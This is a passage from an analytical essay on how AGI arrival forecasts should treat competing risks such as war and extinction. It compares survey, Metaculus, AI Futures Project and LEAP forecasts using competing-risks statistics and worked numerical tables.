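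The format of a question can also hide the possibility of no AGI. Manifold's question has a range ending in 2100 and displays an expected date, which was in 2036. An average like this must either assign futures without AGI a year in the range or leave them out.

A catastrophe could also lead Metaculus to annul a question. Its administrators do this when events overturn a key assumption, and annulled questions aren't scored. The platform advises question writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails, but acknowledges that many assumptions go unstated. Writers could easily omit the assumption that civilization will still be running in 2050. If survivors of a collapse annulled the AGI question, forecasts would be scored only in worlds without a collapse.

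Extinction would have the same effect whatever the rules, because nobody would be left to resolve the question. In the earlier example, with hazards of 4 and 1 percent a year, the probability of AGI within 25 years is 57.1 percent. If every catastrophe in that example is an extinction, somebody can resolve the question in only 85.7 percent of histories, and the answer is yes in 66.6 percent of those (57.1 ÷ 85.7).

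A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore enter 66.6 percent. This is higher than the no-disruption figure of 63.2 percent because histories in which catastrophe comes first are never scored, and only 43 percent of those would otherwise have had AGI in time. A bettor has the same incentive, since winnings from a bet on extinction would be worthless.

The difference is small when forecasters expect AGI within a few years, as they do on Metaculus now. It could be large for a question about 2100, and nobody can correct it by checking the forecasters' records, since the records exist only in worlds that survived. A real-world forecast of this kind depends on forecasters answering honestly even when honesty can't improve their score.

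### Asking AI experts about wars

The most serious objection to real-world forecasts is that they require AI experts to predict events outside their expertise. A researcher who has spent her career on neural networks may know a lot about how soon AGI could arrive, but she has no special insight into Chinese foreign policy or the next pandemic. If her forecast has to account for such events, it mixes her expert views on AI with her amateur views on war and pandemics, and readers can't separate the two.

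Suppose two researchers each give about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. One thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the technology will be ready and a 10 percent chance of a disruption that would delay or prevent AGI. The other puts these chances at 80 percent and 50 percent. Readers can't tell from the published forecasts that the two disagree sharply about AI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had this problem themselves. They write that they are not experts in war and rely heavily on other forecasters, whose figures imply a 36 to 71 percent chance of a conflict over Taiwan over 15 years. But because they published all ten factors rather than only the overall 0.4 percent, a reader who distrusts their views on Taiwan can replace that number and keep the rest.

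This is also the best reply to the objection. AI researchers can estimate how fast AGI would arrive while research continues, and specialists in war or disease can estimate how likely a disruption is and how long it would last. Someone else can then combine these estimates into a real-world probability. Metaculus already has a format that could help, called the conditional pair. Users forecast one event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. When it becomes clear whether the other event happened, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose assumption was false and scores the remaining one.

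But the two groups can't work in complete isolation. If progress in AI makes war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe, a war specialist needs to know how fast AI is advancing in the scenario she is asked about. War specialists also can't estimate how much a given war would slow AI research, so an AI researcher has to do that.

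## The case for setting disruption aside

AI researchers can leave war and disease to other specialists only if the question they answer excludes those risks. Some forecasters therefore ask when AGI would arrive if nothing interfered. The largest survey of AI researchers does this, and the AI Futures Project has done so since August 2026. Both have good reasons, but their conditions exclude different things, and neither produces exactly the no-disruption probability, which removes only competing events.

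### A survey that assumes undisrupted science

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025. Earlier surveys in the series took place in 2016 and 2022, and this one seems to be the latest.

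Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This milestone is more demanding than AGI because it covers physical work, but respondents were to consider only whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone used them. They were also told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the combined answers of 1,714 people gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

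Nobody knows how much the assumption about undisrupted science changed the answers, because Grace and colleagues didn't vary it between respondents. They did vary how they asked for forecasts, giving half the respondents fixed years and asking for probabilities, and giving the other half fixed probabilities and asking for years. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

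The only evidence is indirect. A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, without being told to assume undisrupted science. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the estimate for every task, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents who expected major disruption might account for the gap.

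Disruption probably explains little of the gap between the two groups' answers, since respondents would have to expect it to delay AI by about seven decades. The questions also differed in other ways. The second group was first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Researchers could measure the effect of disruption by telling a random half of respondents to set it aside and asking everyone about the same milestone.

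### A curve that always reaches 100 percent

The survey's combined forecast is an average of gamma curves, one for each respondent. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Γ(k) is the value of the same integral taken to infinity, so F(t) approaches 100 percent for any k and θ. An average of such curves does too, so the survey's curve approaches 100 percent no matter how many respondents doubt that the milestone is possible.

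Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that such machines are impossible, so she would never put the chance of success above 60 percent. She gives a 30 percent chance of success within 10 years, 45 percent within 20 and 56 percent within 40. A gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 125 years comes within about 2 points of all three answers, but it reaches 79 percent after 100 years and 93 percent after 200.

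Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach a fixed level, such as 90 percent, could answer "never". Grace and colleagues recorded this answer as 100 million years. The exact number did not affect their results, but this coding treats "never" as a very late arrival.

This matters little for the 2047 figure, which falls within the range of years that respondents considered, but it matters more for estimates from the curve of the chance of AGI by 2200 or the chance that it never arrives. The assumption that science continues undisrupted rules out extinction as a reason AGI might never arrive, but not the possibility that the technology can't be built.

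### The AI Futures Project's change of question

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, describes the project's main forecasts as being for "what will happen in the world". The project's AGI milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035.

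In its August update, the AI Futures Project explained that its members had not all been forecasting the same thing. Its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but members had given this little thought, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

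The August update focuses on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. The project reported in August that its timelines had shortened slightly again. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

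Part of any change between January and August could come from the new condition rather than from new evidence about AI. A forecaster who had been allowing for regulation would get earlier dates by leaving it out. The project's members had mostly not allowed for it, so the effect is probably small, but the two sets of dates are not strictly comparable.

Disruption fits poorly into their method because the trends they extrapolate contain no information about whether, for example, China will invade Taiwan in 2027. In a simple version of the method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, which is an improvement of 1 over working without AI. He thinks this improvement doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times, or an improvement of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, which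 is about 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The project's other two methods extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

### Reasons to leave disruption out

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. Assuming no disruption lets respondents answer mostly from what they know. It can't remove politics entirely, because a forecast of undisturbed research still depends on how much companies and governments will spend on it.

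Setting disruption aside also makes answers easier to compare between people and over time. The three surveys in the series gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, 2060 and 2047. Between the first and the last, there was a pandemic and Russia invaded Ukraine. If respondents had factored disruption into their forecasts, some of the 13-year shift between the last two surveys could have come from changing views about war. Most of the shift should instead reflect changing views about AI, as long as respondents followed the instruction to set disruption aside.

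Planners can then add their own estimates of risk. Suppose AI researchers agree on a constant hazard of 4 percent a year for AGI, so that the no-disruption probability is 63.2 percent after 25 years. Three governments use this forecast but have different views about catastrophe. If AGI and catastrophe are independent, they get these probabilities that AGI actually arrives within 25 years:

| Government's hazard of catastrophe | Probability of AGI within 25 years |
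|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 61.9% |
| 1% a year | 57.1% |
| 3% a year | 47.2% |

A government that receives only the 57.1 percent can't make this adjustment unless the forecaster has published her view of catastrophe. Planners also need the whole curve for AGI, not just its median, because the effect depends on which event comes first.

The case for leaving out government slowdowns is even stronger, because a government may use the forecast to decide whether to slow AI down. To make that decision, it needs to know how fast AI would advance if it did nothing, so a forecast that already includes a guess about its decision is of little help. Such a forecast can also be self-defeating. If a forecaster gives a late date because she expects strict regulation, and legislators conclude that they can wait, the regulation she expected may never come.

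Setting disruption aside suits the AI Futures Project, because its members want AI development to slow down in some circumstances. According to its list of posts, the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation, eleven days before the August forecasts. It also changed its model so that it can predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI. To measure what such a policy would achieve, the group needs a forecast that assumes the policy isn't adopted.

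### What counts as a disruption

The survey didn't define "major negative disruption". The project's condition gives government intervention as its example, so it is clearer about governments but vague about much else. Progress at "the fastest technically feasible speed", taken literally, might require unlimited money and no delays for safety testing. The project's model instead uses estimated trends in computing power and staff, so in practice the condition seems to mean that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

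The table gives a reasonable reading of both conditions for six events. Only the first is certainly a competing event.

| Event | Competing event? | Does the survey's condition exclude it? | Does the project's condition exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War that closes chip factories for five years | No | Probably | Probably |
| Legal limit on computing power for AI | Only if permanent | Unclear | Yes |
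| Company holds back a model for safety tests | No | No | Probably |
| Investors stop funding AI | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Researchers reach a technical dead end | No | No | No |

The legal limit is a hard case for the survey because most human scientific activity would continue as before. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 without a limit, a 40 percent chance of a limit, and no chance of reaching the milestone by then with one. The first counts the limit as a disruption, so she ignores it and answers 50 percent. The second doesn't, so he multiplies 50 percent by the 60 percent chance of no limit and answers 30 percent. Their answers differ by 20 points only because they interpret the question differently.

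Both conditions exclude many delays as well as competing events, so they usually give higher probabilities than the no-disruption probability. War could be an exception, because it might lead governments to spend far more on military AI. A forecaster who sets war aside also excludes that extra spending, so she could forecast a later date than if she had included war.

### When AGI and war have a common cause

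The calculation for the three governments assumed that AGI and catastrophe are independent, but rivalry between countries could make both more likely by driving investment in AI and raising the risk of war.

Suppose there is an even chance that the world's leading powers are racing to build AGI. The annual hazards are 8 percent for AGI and 2 percent for catastrophe if they are racing, and 2 percent and 0.5 percent if they are not. Across both cases, there is a 55.3 percent chance that AGI arrives within 25 years, a 13.8 percent chance that catastrophe comes first, and a 30.9 percent chance that neither happens.

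If we could prevent every catastrophe without changing the rivalry, AGI would arrive within 25 years in 86.5 percent of racing worlds and 39.3 percent of calm ones, for an average of 62.9 percent.

Now suppose a second forecaster thinks there is only one kind of world, in which AGI and catastrophe are independent and both hazards fall over time. She can choose hazards that exactly match the first forecaster's predictions of how often each event comes first in every year. Her hazard of AGI would start at 5 percent a year and fall to 2.8 percent by year 25, matching the first forecaster's average, which falls as racing worlds reach AGI or catastrophe and drop out. But if catastrophe were removed, she would put the chance of AGI at 61.0 percent, compared with the first forecaster's 62.9 percent.

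We can't tell which of the two forecasts is right from data on which event came first and when, however much we have. If a catastrophe ends a history in year 10, we don't observe whether AGI would have arrived in year 12 or year 80. The forecasts are close in this example, but they would differ more if catastrophe were more common or more closely tied to the race. To choose between them, we would need other evidence, such as whether countries that invest more in AI also take more military risks.

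How the forecaster imagines removing catastrophe matters much more, as it did in the earlier lung cancer example. Young and colleagues treat the removal as a hypothetical intervention, which may have other effects. A treaty that ended the race might prevent every catastrophe, but it would also turn racing worlds into calm ones, where AGI arrives later.

| What the forecaster does about catastrophe | Probability of AGI within 25 years |
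|---|---|
| Leaves it in | 55.3% |
| Keeps only histories with no catastrophe by year 25 | 58.5% |
| Treats it as censoring | 61.0% |
| Prevents each catastrophe but leaves the race | 62.9% |
| Ends the race, which prevents every catastrophe | 39.3% |

The last two rows both describe a world without catastrophe, but their probabilities differ by almost 24 points. If the race has ended, AGI is even less likely than in the real-world forecast, which includes catastrophe. A survey respondent told to assume no major disruption could have either world in mind.

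The second row, which assumes that the hazard of catastrophe stays the same after AGI arrives, shows another ambiguity. A forecaster can condition on no catastrophe, which discards the histories that have one, or imagine preventing one, which keeps those histories but changes what happens in them. Conditioning gives a lower figure here because it discards more racing worlds than calm ones.

The AI Futures Project calls its forecasts conditional, but its reason for the condition and the way its model works suggest an intervention that removes disruption from the model. The difference between conditioning and intervening could be large for government slowdowns. Governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the histories in which they never step in would disproportionately be those with slow AI progress. Literal conditioning would therefore give later dates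 than a model in which AI advances quickly and governments leave it alone.

In Young and colleagues' framework, an analyst who has measured the causes that the two events share can adjust for them. Here, a forecaster who can name the shared cause can do the same by forecasting racing and calm worlds separately, removing catastrophe within each, and averaging the results, which gives the correct 62.9 percent. This also means publishing the probability of a race, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. A single survey question doesn't allow this adjustment, because respondents don't report which kind of world they had in mind.

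### Readers who lose the condition

Even a well-defined condition helps only if readers see it. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, leaves out the assumption that science continues undisrupted, although the article includes it. Anyone who read only the headline would take 50 percent as the chance of this happening whether or not science is disrupted.

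The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* keeps the condition but rewords it as scientific progress continuing "unabated". This is stricter than the condition respondents were given, because a modest slowdown would violate it without being a major disruption. It is closer to the AI Futures Project's condition than to the original.

Researchers also set disruption aside when they compare forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare their median of 2047 with other forecasts, including a Metaculus median of 2031, without repeating that their own figure assumes undisrupted science. The Metaculus question makes no such assumption. Accounting for disruption in the survey's forecast would only have widened the 16-year gap, so the omission does little harm here. It would matter more if the two dates were close, because readers might think the forecasters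 agreed.

In January the AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the year it once considered most likely with a later prediction based on median estimates, as if they were the same kind of figure. It accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed the comparable figures prominently. The new condition is more complicated than that distinction and also easy to miss, since the August update puts it in brackets in the summary and explains it in an appendix.

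## The case for giving the date on condition that AGI arrives

Some forecasters think AGI may never arrive, because of extinction, lasting collapse or a technical barrier that nobody overcomes. A forecaster who puts the chance that AGI ever arrives at 40 percent has no median arrival date, because her probability that it has arrived by a given date never reaches 50 percent. She can still give the 40 percent along with a date that assumes AGI arrives. For example, she might say that if AGI arrives, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after.

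Multiplying the two parts gives the cumulative incidence:

F(t) = P(AGI ever arrives) × P(AGI arrives by t, given that it ever arrives)

Her real-world probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 percent times 50 percent, or 20 percent. *Smooth semi‐nonparametric (SNP) estimation of the cumulative incidence function* (Nguyen Duc and Wolbers, 2017) uses the same product to analyze a clinical trial in a fungal form of meningitis. If she gives a whole curve for the conditional date, the two-part statement loses no information, since anyone can multiply that curve by the probability that AGI ever arrives to recover F(t). She can also replace "ever" with a distant year.

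### An 80 percent chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute used a distant year in its spring 2026 forecasts, which came from the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. The last column of the table shows the median expert's conditional probabilities multiplied by the 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100.

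| Year | Probability given AGI before 2100 | Real-world probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The real-world probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent. That happens between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving, with a conditional median of 2047, so their real-world probability of AGI by 2047 is about 40 percent.

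The institute's heading for this result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The text below gives the condition, but someone who read only the heading would probably take it to mean even odds by 2050.

Multiplying the panel's medians only approximates the median of the panelists' own products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90, 30 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the panelists' own products are 54, 24 and 47.5 percent, with a median of 47.5 percent. The two methods would give the same result if ranking the panelists by their first estimate put them in the same order as ranking them by their second. The real panel's rankings probably match more closely than those of these three panelists.

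The panelists were also forecasting a judgment by more than half of the panel that AGI exists. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticized an earlier LEAP question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". Panelists were asked what share of the panel would choose that description, but the institute's report at first presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability, but the panel could still be wrong about whether AGI exists.

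In one of titotal's examples, someone gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks the panel has a 90 percent chance of recognizing it if it happens and a 20 percent chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't, so she should give a 36 percent chance that the panel declares it. With the same error rates for AGI, a panelist who gave the verdict an 80 percent chance would give AGI itself about 86 percent. The panel might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived, which would make its dates later than the event. The institute's researchers defended asking about verdicts because people may disagree about what has happened, and nobody can score the forecasts without an agreed outcome. That seems a good reason to ask about verdicts on AGI too, since people define AGI in many ways.

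Anyone trying to prevent extinction also needs to know how much of the missing 20 percent is extinction before AGI and how much is slow progress. If it is all slow progress, preventing extinction would not change the chance of AGI before 2100. If it is all extinction, preventing it would put that chance somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, depending on when AGI would have arrived had humanity survived.

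The dates may be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached that rate on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Alice's three medians

In *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant criticizes a common question, which asks for the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, conditional on no other collapse of civilization happening first. He thinks most people instead estimate when AGI would arrive if other catastrophes didn't exist. He considers that estimate more useful, but some people answer the question as worded.

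In his example, Alice thinks that without nuclear war, AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She also thinks that without AGI, a nuclear war that causes extinction would be equally likely at any time in that period. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

If war is removed, her median for AGI is year 50. In the real world, AGI can arrive in year u only if war has not come first, which has probability 1 − u/100. Her cumulative incidence is therefore

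F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1/100)(1 − u/100) du = t/100 − t²/20,000

This reaches 50 percent only at year 100, because AGI and war are equally likely to come first. To get the probability given that AGI comes first, she divides F(t) by 50 percent:

P(AGI by t, given that AGI comes first) = 1 − (1 − t/100)²

Setting this to one half gives t = 100 × (1 − 1/√2), or about year 29. Garrabrant's post gives 33 years as the median, but that is the mean. By year 33 the conditional probability is 55 percent.

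| Year | War removed | Real world | Given that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 29 | 29% | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The conditional date is earlier because AGI is less likely to come before the war if it would arrive late. The chance of AGI coming first is 90 percent if it would arrive in year 10, but only 10 percent if it would arrive in year 90. Conditioning on AGI coming first therefore keeps year-10 arrivals nine times as often as year-90 arrivals. This makes the date earlier even though AI research goes no faster in Alice's world than in one without war.

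With constant hazards, too, a higher risk of catastrophe makes the conditional date earlier. The AGI hazard in this table is always 4 percent a year.

| Catastrophe hazard per year | AGI ever arrives | Median wait, given that it arrives | Real-world probability reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17.3 years | 17.3 years |
| 0.5% | 88.9% | 15.4 years | 18.4 years |
| 1% | 80% | 13.9 years | 19.6 years |
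| 3% | 57.1% | 9.9 years | 29.7 years |

Halving the hazard of catastrophe from 1 to 0.5 percent makes AGI more likely to arrive by any given date, but it also moves the conditional median a year and a half later. A reader who saw only the conditional medians might think that the last row described the world with the fastest AI progress.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post found a related problem with setbacks. Suppose AGI would arrive in year 30 without a war, but there is a 40 percent chance of a war that delays it. If the delay is 10 years, the average arrival date is year 34. If it is 100 years, the average is year 70, and if it is 1,000 years, the average is year 430. But if the war prevents AGI permanently, the average given that AGI arrives leaves out the histories with a war and drops back to year 30. The cumulative incidence has no such jump. The probability of AGI by year 100 is 60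 percent whether the delay lasts 100 years, 1,000 years or forever.

### Drawing another future

Garrabrant proposed a different procedure for people who want to set catastrophe aside. Suppose Alice draws one of her possible futures at random and gets one that ends in nuclear war in year 30. With ordinary conditioning, she would discard it and draw again from all her futures, including those in which AGI arrives in year 5. Under Garrabrant's procedure, she draws again only from futures in which neither AGI nor war has happened by year 30. If the new future also ends in war, she repeats the step using the date of that war, and continues until she draws a future that ends in AGI.

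Since each replacement starts when the ruined future ended, it can't add an arrival before that time, and Alice's median goes back to year 50. The Kaplan–Meier method does the same thing when it divides a ruined history's probability among the histories still open, so the procedure always gives the naive curve.

Another commenter suggested weighting each future by the inverse of the probability of nuclear war before its AGI date. Taken literally, this gives the most weight to the earliest arrivals and makes the bias worse. The right weight is the inverse of the probability of avoiding war until that date. AGI due in year 90 has a one in ten chance of coming before the war, so each future in which it does counts ten times. This weighting also restores the median of 50.

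Other commenters objected that AGI and nuclear war could have common causes. One pointed out that if the pace of technology or political events affects both, it is unclear what Garrabrant's procedure measures. It would be simpler to ask Alice what she would predict if war were removed from her model. Another argued that military conflict raises the risk of nuclear war and drives investment in computing, as with ENIAC, an early computer used for artillery tables and nuclear weapon simulations.

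These objections seem right. In the previous section's example of racing and calm worlds, Garrabrant's procedure would give a 61.0 percent chance of AGI within 25 years, whereas preventing each catastrophe without stopping the race would give 62.9 percent. The procedure corrects the bias toward early arrivals, but if the futures that ended in catastrophe differed from the rest, it can't show what would have happened in them without the catastrophe.

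### "No catastrophe first" has two meanings

The question that made Garrabrant cringe is also ambiguous. When a forecaster is asked for the chance of AGI within 25 years, given that no catastrophe comes first, they could assume either that AGI eventually arrives before any catastrophe or only that no catastrophe precedes AGI within those 25 years.

Medical statisticians have studied the version with a time limit. Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues, in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*, credit it to Pepe and Mori, who discussed it in *Kaplan—Meier marginal or conditional probability curves* (1993) as an alternative to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It is the cumulative incidence of AGI divided by the probability that catastrophe has not come first by time t:

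P(AGI by t, given no catastrophe first by t) = F(t) ÷ (1 − probability that catastrophe has come first by t)

With hazards of 4 percent a year for AGI and 1 percent for catastrophe, the results are:

| | 10 years | 25 years | 75 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world probability | 31.5% | 57.1% | 78.1% | 19.6 years |
| Naive probability | 33.0% | 63.2% | 95.0% | 17.3 years |
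| Given no catastrophe first by that year | 34.2% | 66.6% | 97.1% | 16.2 years |
| Given that AGI ever comes first | 39.3% | 71.3% | 97.6% | 13.9 years |

By year 25, AGI has come first in 5,708 of 10,000 histories, catastrophe has come first in 1,427, and neither has happened in 2,865. Excluding the 1,427 histories gives 5,708 arrivals out of 8,573, or 66.6 percent. But catastrophe will come first in 573 of the remaining 2,865. Conditioning on AGI ever coming first also excludes those 573, which gives 5,708 out of 8,000, or 71.3 percent.

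Both figures are above the naive 63.2 percent, which in this example is also the real chance of AGI in a world without catastrophe. They are higher because a catastrophe counts only if it comes before AGI. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent after AGI arrived, a catastrophe would follow AGI by year 25 in 785 histories. Conditioning on catastrophe not coming first counts all of these as arrivals, whereas conditioning on no catastrophe at all by year 25 would remove them and lower the figure to exactly 63.2 percent.

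Unlike the naive method, conditioning on AGI ever coming first distorts even a short forecast. The forecaster divides by the 80 percent chance that AGI ever comes first, so the result is 1.25 times the real-world probability at every horizon.

### The word "ever"

A forecaster who conditions on AGI ever arriving needs to know how likely that is, which depends on events far beyond the period she can model. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers report the same problem as a standing criticism of the two-part form in medicine. If a study is short compared with the time events take, its data provide little information about how many patients will eventually have each type of event. Nguyen Duc and Wolbers therefore treat the form as a mathematical convenience and estimate probabilities only for the period they observed.

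Jackson, Tom and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of two frameworks for multi-state modelling*, tested the two-part form on 5,470 people admitted to English hospitals with COVID-19. They estimated the probability that each patient would next go to intensive care, die or be discharged, and then the time until each event given that it happened. They compared this with a model built from cause-specific hazards. The two models gave similar probabilities and almost the same median times, but differed on the longest stays, even though only about 10 percent of outcomes were missing. The two-part model gave longer average times to death outside intensive care because it assumed that everyone still in hospital might die there, while the hazard model allowed for some patients to be at no risk. Jackson and colleagues found the two-part model easier to interpret, but the hazard model fitted the data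 better overall.

A forecaster is missing much more information than that. In the base example, 29 percent of histories are still open at year 25. If AGI arrived in none of them, the chance of AGI ever arriving would be 57.1 percent, and the median wait, given that it arrives, would be 8.8 years. If it arrived in all of them, and arrivals before year 25 were unchanged, the chance would be 85.7 percent and the median wait at most 15.3 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every probability for the next 25 years and still give conditional medians more than six years apart.

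If the condition is that AGI arrives by a year such as 2100, rather than that it ever arrives, forecasters don't have to predict the distant future. But the conditional date then excludes cases where progress is too slow to produce AGI by that year, as well as cases where a catastrophe prevents it.

### Plans that matter only if AGI arrives

The two-part form is best for people whose work matters only if AGI arrives. Suppose someone in Alice's world is considering a 40-year project to make AGI safe. AGI has a 32 percent chance of arriving before the project is finished in the real world, and a 40 percent chance in a world without war. But if war comes first, it makes no difference whether the project was on time. Of the futures in which AGI comes first, 64 percent have it arriving within 40 years, so the project is more likely than not to be late when it is needed. Whoever plans the schedule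 should use the 64 percent. A funder choosing between this project and one to prevent nuclear war also needs to know that AGI has only a 50 percent chance of coming first.

A conditional date is also useful when a forecaster doubts that AGI is possible. Suppose she sees a 40 percent chance that nobody can ever build it. If it can be built, she assumes a hazard of 4 percent a year and no risk of catastrophe. Her probability of AGI within 25 years is 60 percent times 63.2 percent, or 37.9 percent. Her median conditional on arrival is 17.3 years, the same median she would give if she knew AGI was possible. A reader who is 90 percent sure that AGI is possible can replace the 60 percent with 90 percent and keep the forecaster's conditional dates.

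That replacement doesn't work as well for catastrophe. If a reader thinks AGI is less likely to arrive because extinction is more likely to come first, he should also move the conditional dates earlier, as the table of catastrophe hazards shows. He can't work out how much earlier from the two-part statement alone. He needs the forecaster's hazards, or at least her view of when catastrophe might happen.

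*Regression analysis of interval-censored competing risks data with missing causes of failure* gives another advantage of this approach. When an analyst fits a separate Fine–Gray model to each outcome, the probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent. She avoids this by first dividing 100 percent among the possible outcomes. A forecaster can do the same by dividing 100 percent among AGI first, catastrophe first and neither ever happening before she gives any dates.

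None of this helps readers who see only the date. Suppose three forecasters in 2026 expect no catastrophes and each assume a constant hazard of AGI, but disagree about how high it is. Each gives a median year on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

| AGI hazard per year | AGI before 2100 | Median year, given that | Real-world probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 94.8% | 2042 | 2043 |
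| 1% | 52.3% | 2056 | 2095 |
| 0.1% | 7.1% | 2062 | 2719 |

The conditional median can't be later than 2063, the midpoint between 2026 and 2100, however low the hazard. If a journalist reported only the medians, the first and last forecasters would seem to disagree by just 20 years, even though one is almost certain that AGI will arrive this century and the other thinks it almost certainly won't.

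## How much the choice changes an AGI forecast

Extinction is unlikely in any one year, and forecasters already disagree about AGI by decades, so the correction for catastrophe may be too small to matter. Its size is easy to check if the hazards are constant, with a for AGI and c for catastrophe. The naive probability then eventually exceeds the cumulative incidence by c/(a + c). The last three columns show this excess in percentage points.

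| AGI hazard per year | Catastrophe hazard per year | After 25 years | After 75 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1% | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2.2 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2% | 1% | 4.2 | 18.0 | 33.3 |

The two AGI hazards are close to current forecasts. A hazard of 20 percent a year gives a median wait of about three and a half years, close to the Metaculus estimate of April 2030. A hazard of 2 percent gives a median wait of about 35 years, which roughly fits the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100.

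If AGI is close, the correction stays below 5 points even with a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year. If AGI is decades away, the same hazard eventually lowers the probability of AGI by a third, but this difference takes a long time to appear. After 25 years the correction is 4.6 points with short timelines, where it has stopped growing, and 4.2 points with long ones, where it has only begun to grow. It is still a larger share of the long-timeline forecast, at more than a tenth of the naive 39.3 percent, compared with less than a twentieth of the naive 99.3 percent for short timelines.

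The correction can range from negligible to very large, depending on the timeline, the horizon and the hazard of catastrophe, c. Forecasters have published many estimates of when AGI will arrive but few of c.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known source for c is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. They forecast in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organizers scored the long-run forecasts by how well each person predicted the others' answers.

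Rose Hadshar's account of the results, written with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters:

| Event, from any cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The tournament called the first kind of event a catastrophe, but "mass-death event" is a clearer name because such an event would not necessarily prevent AGI. The experts were more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median expert's probability by 2100 at 20 percent for a mass-death event and 6 percent for extinction.

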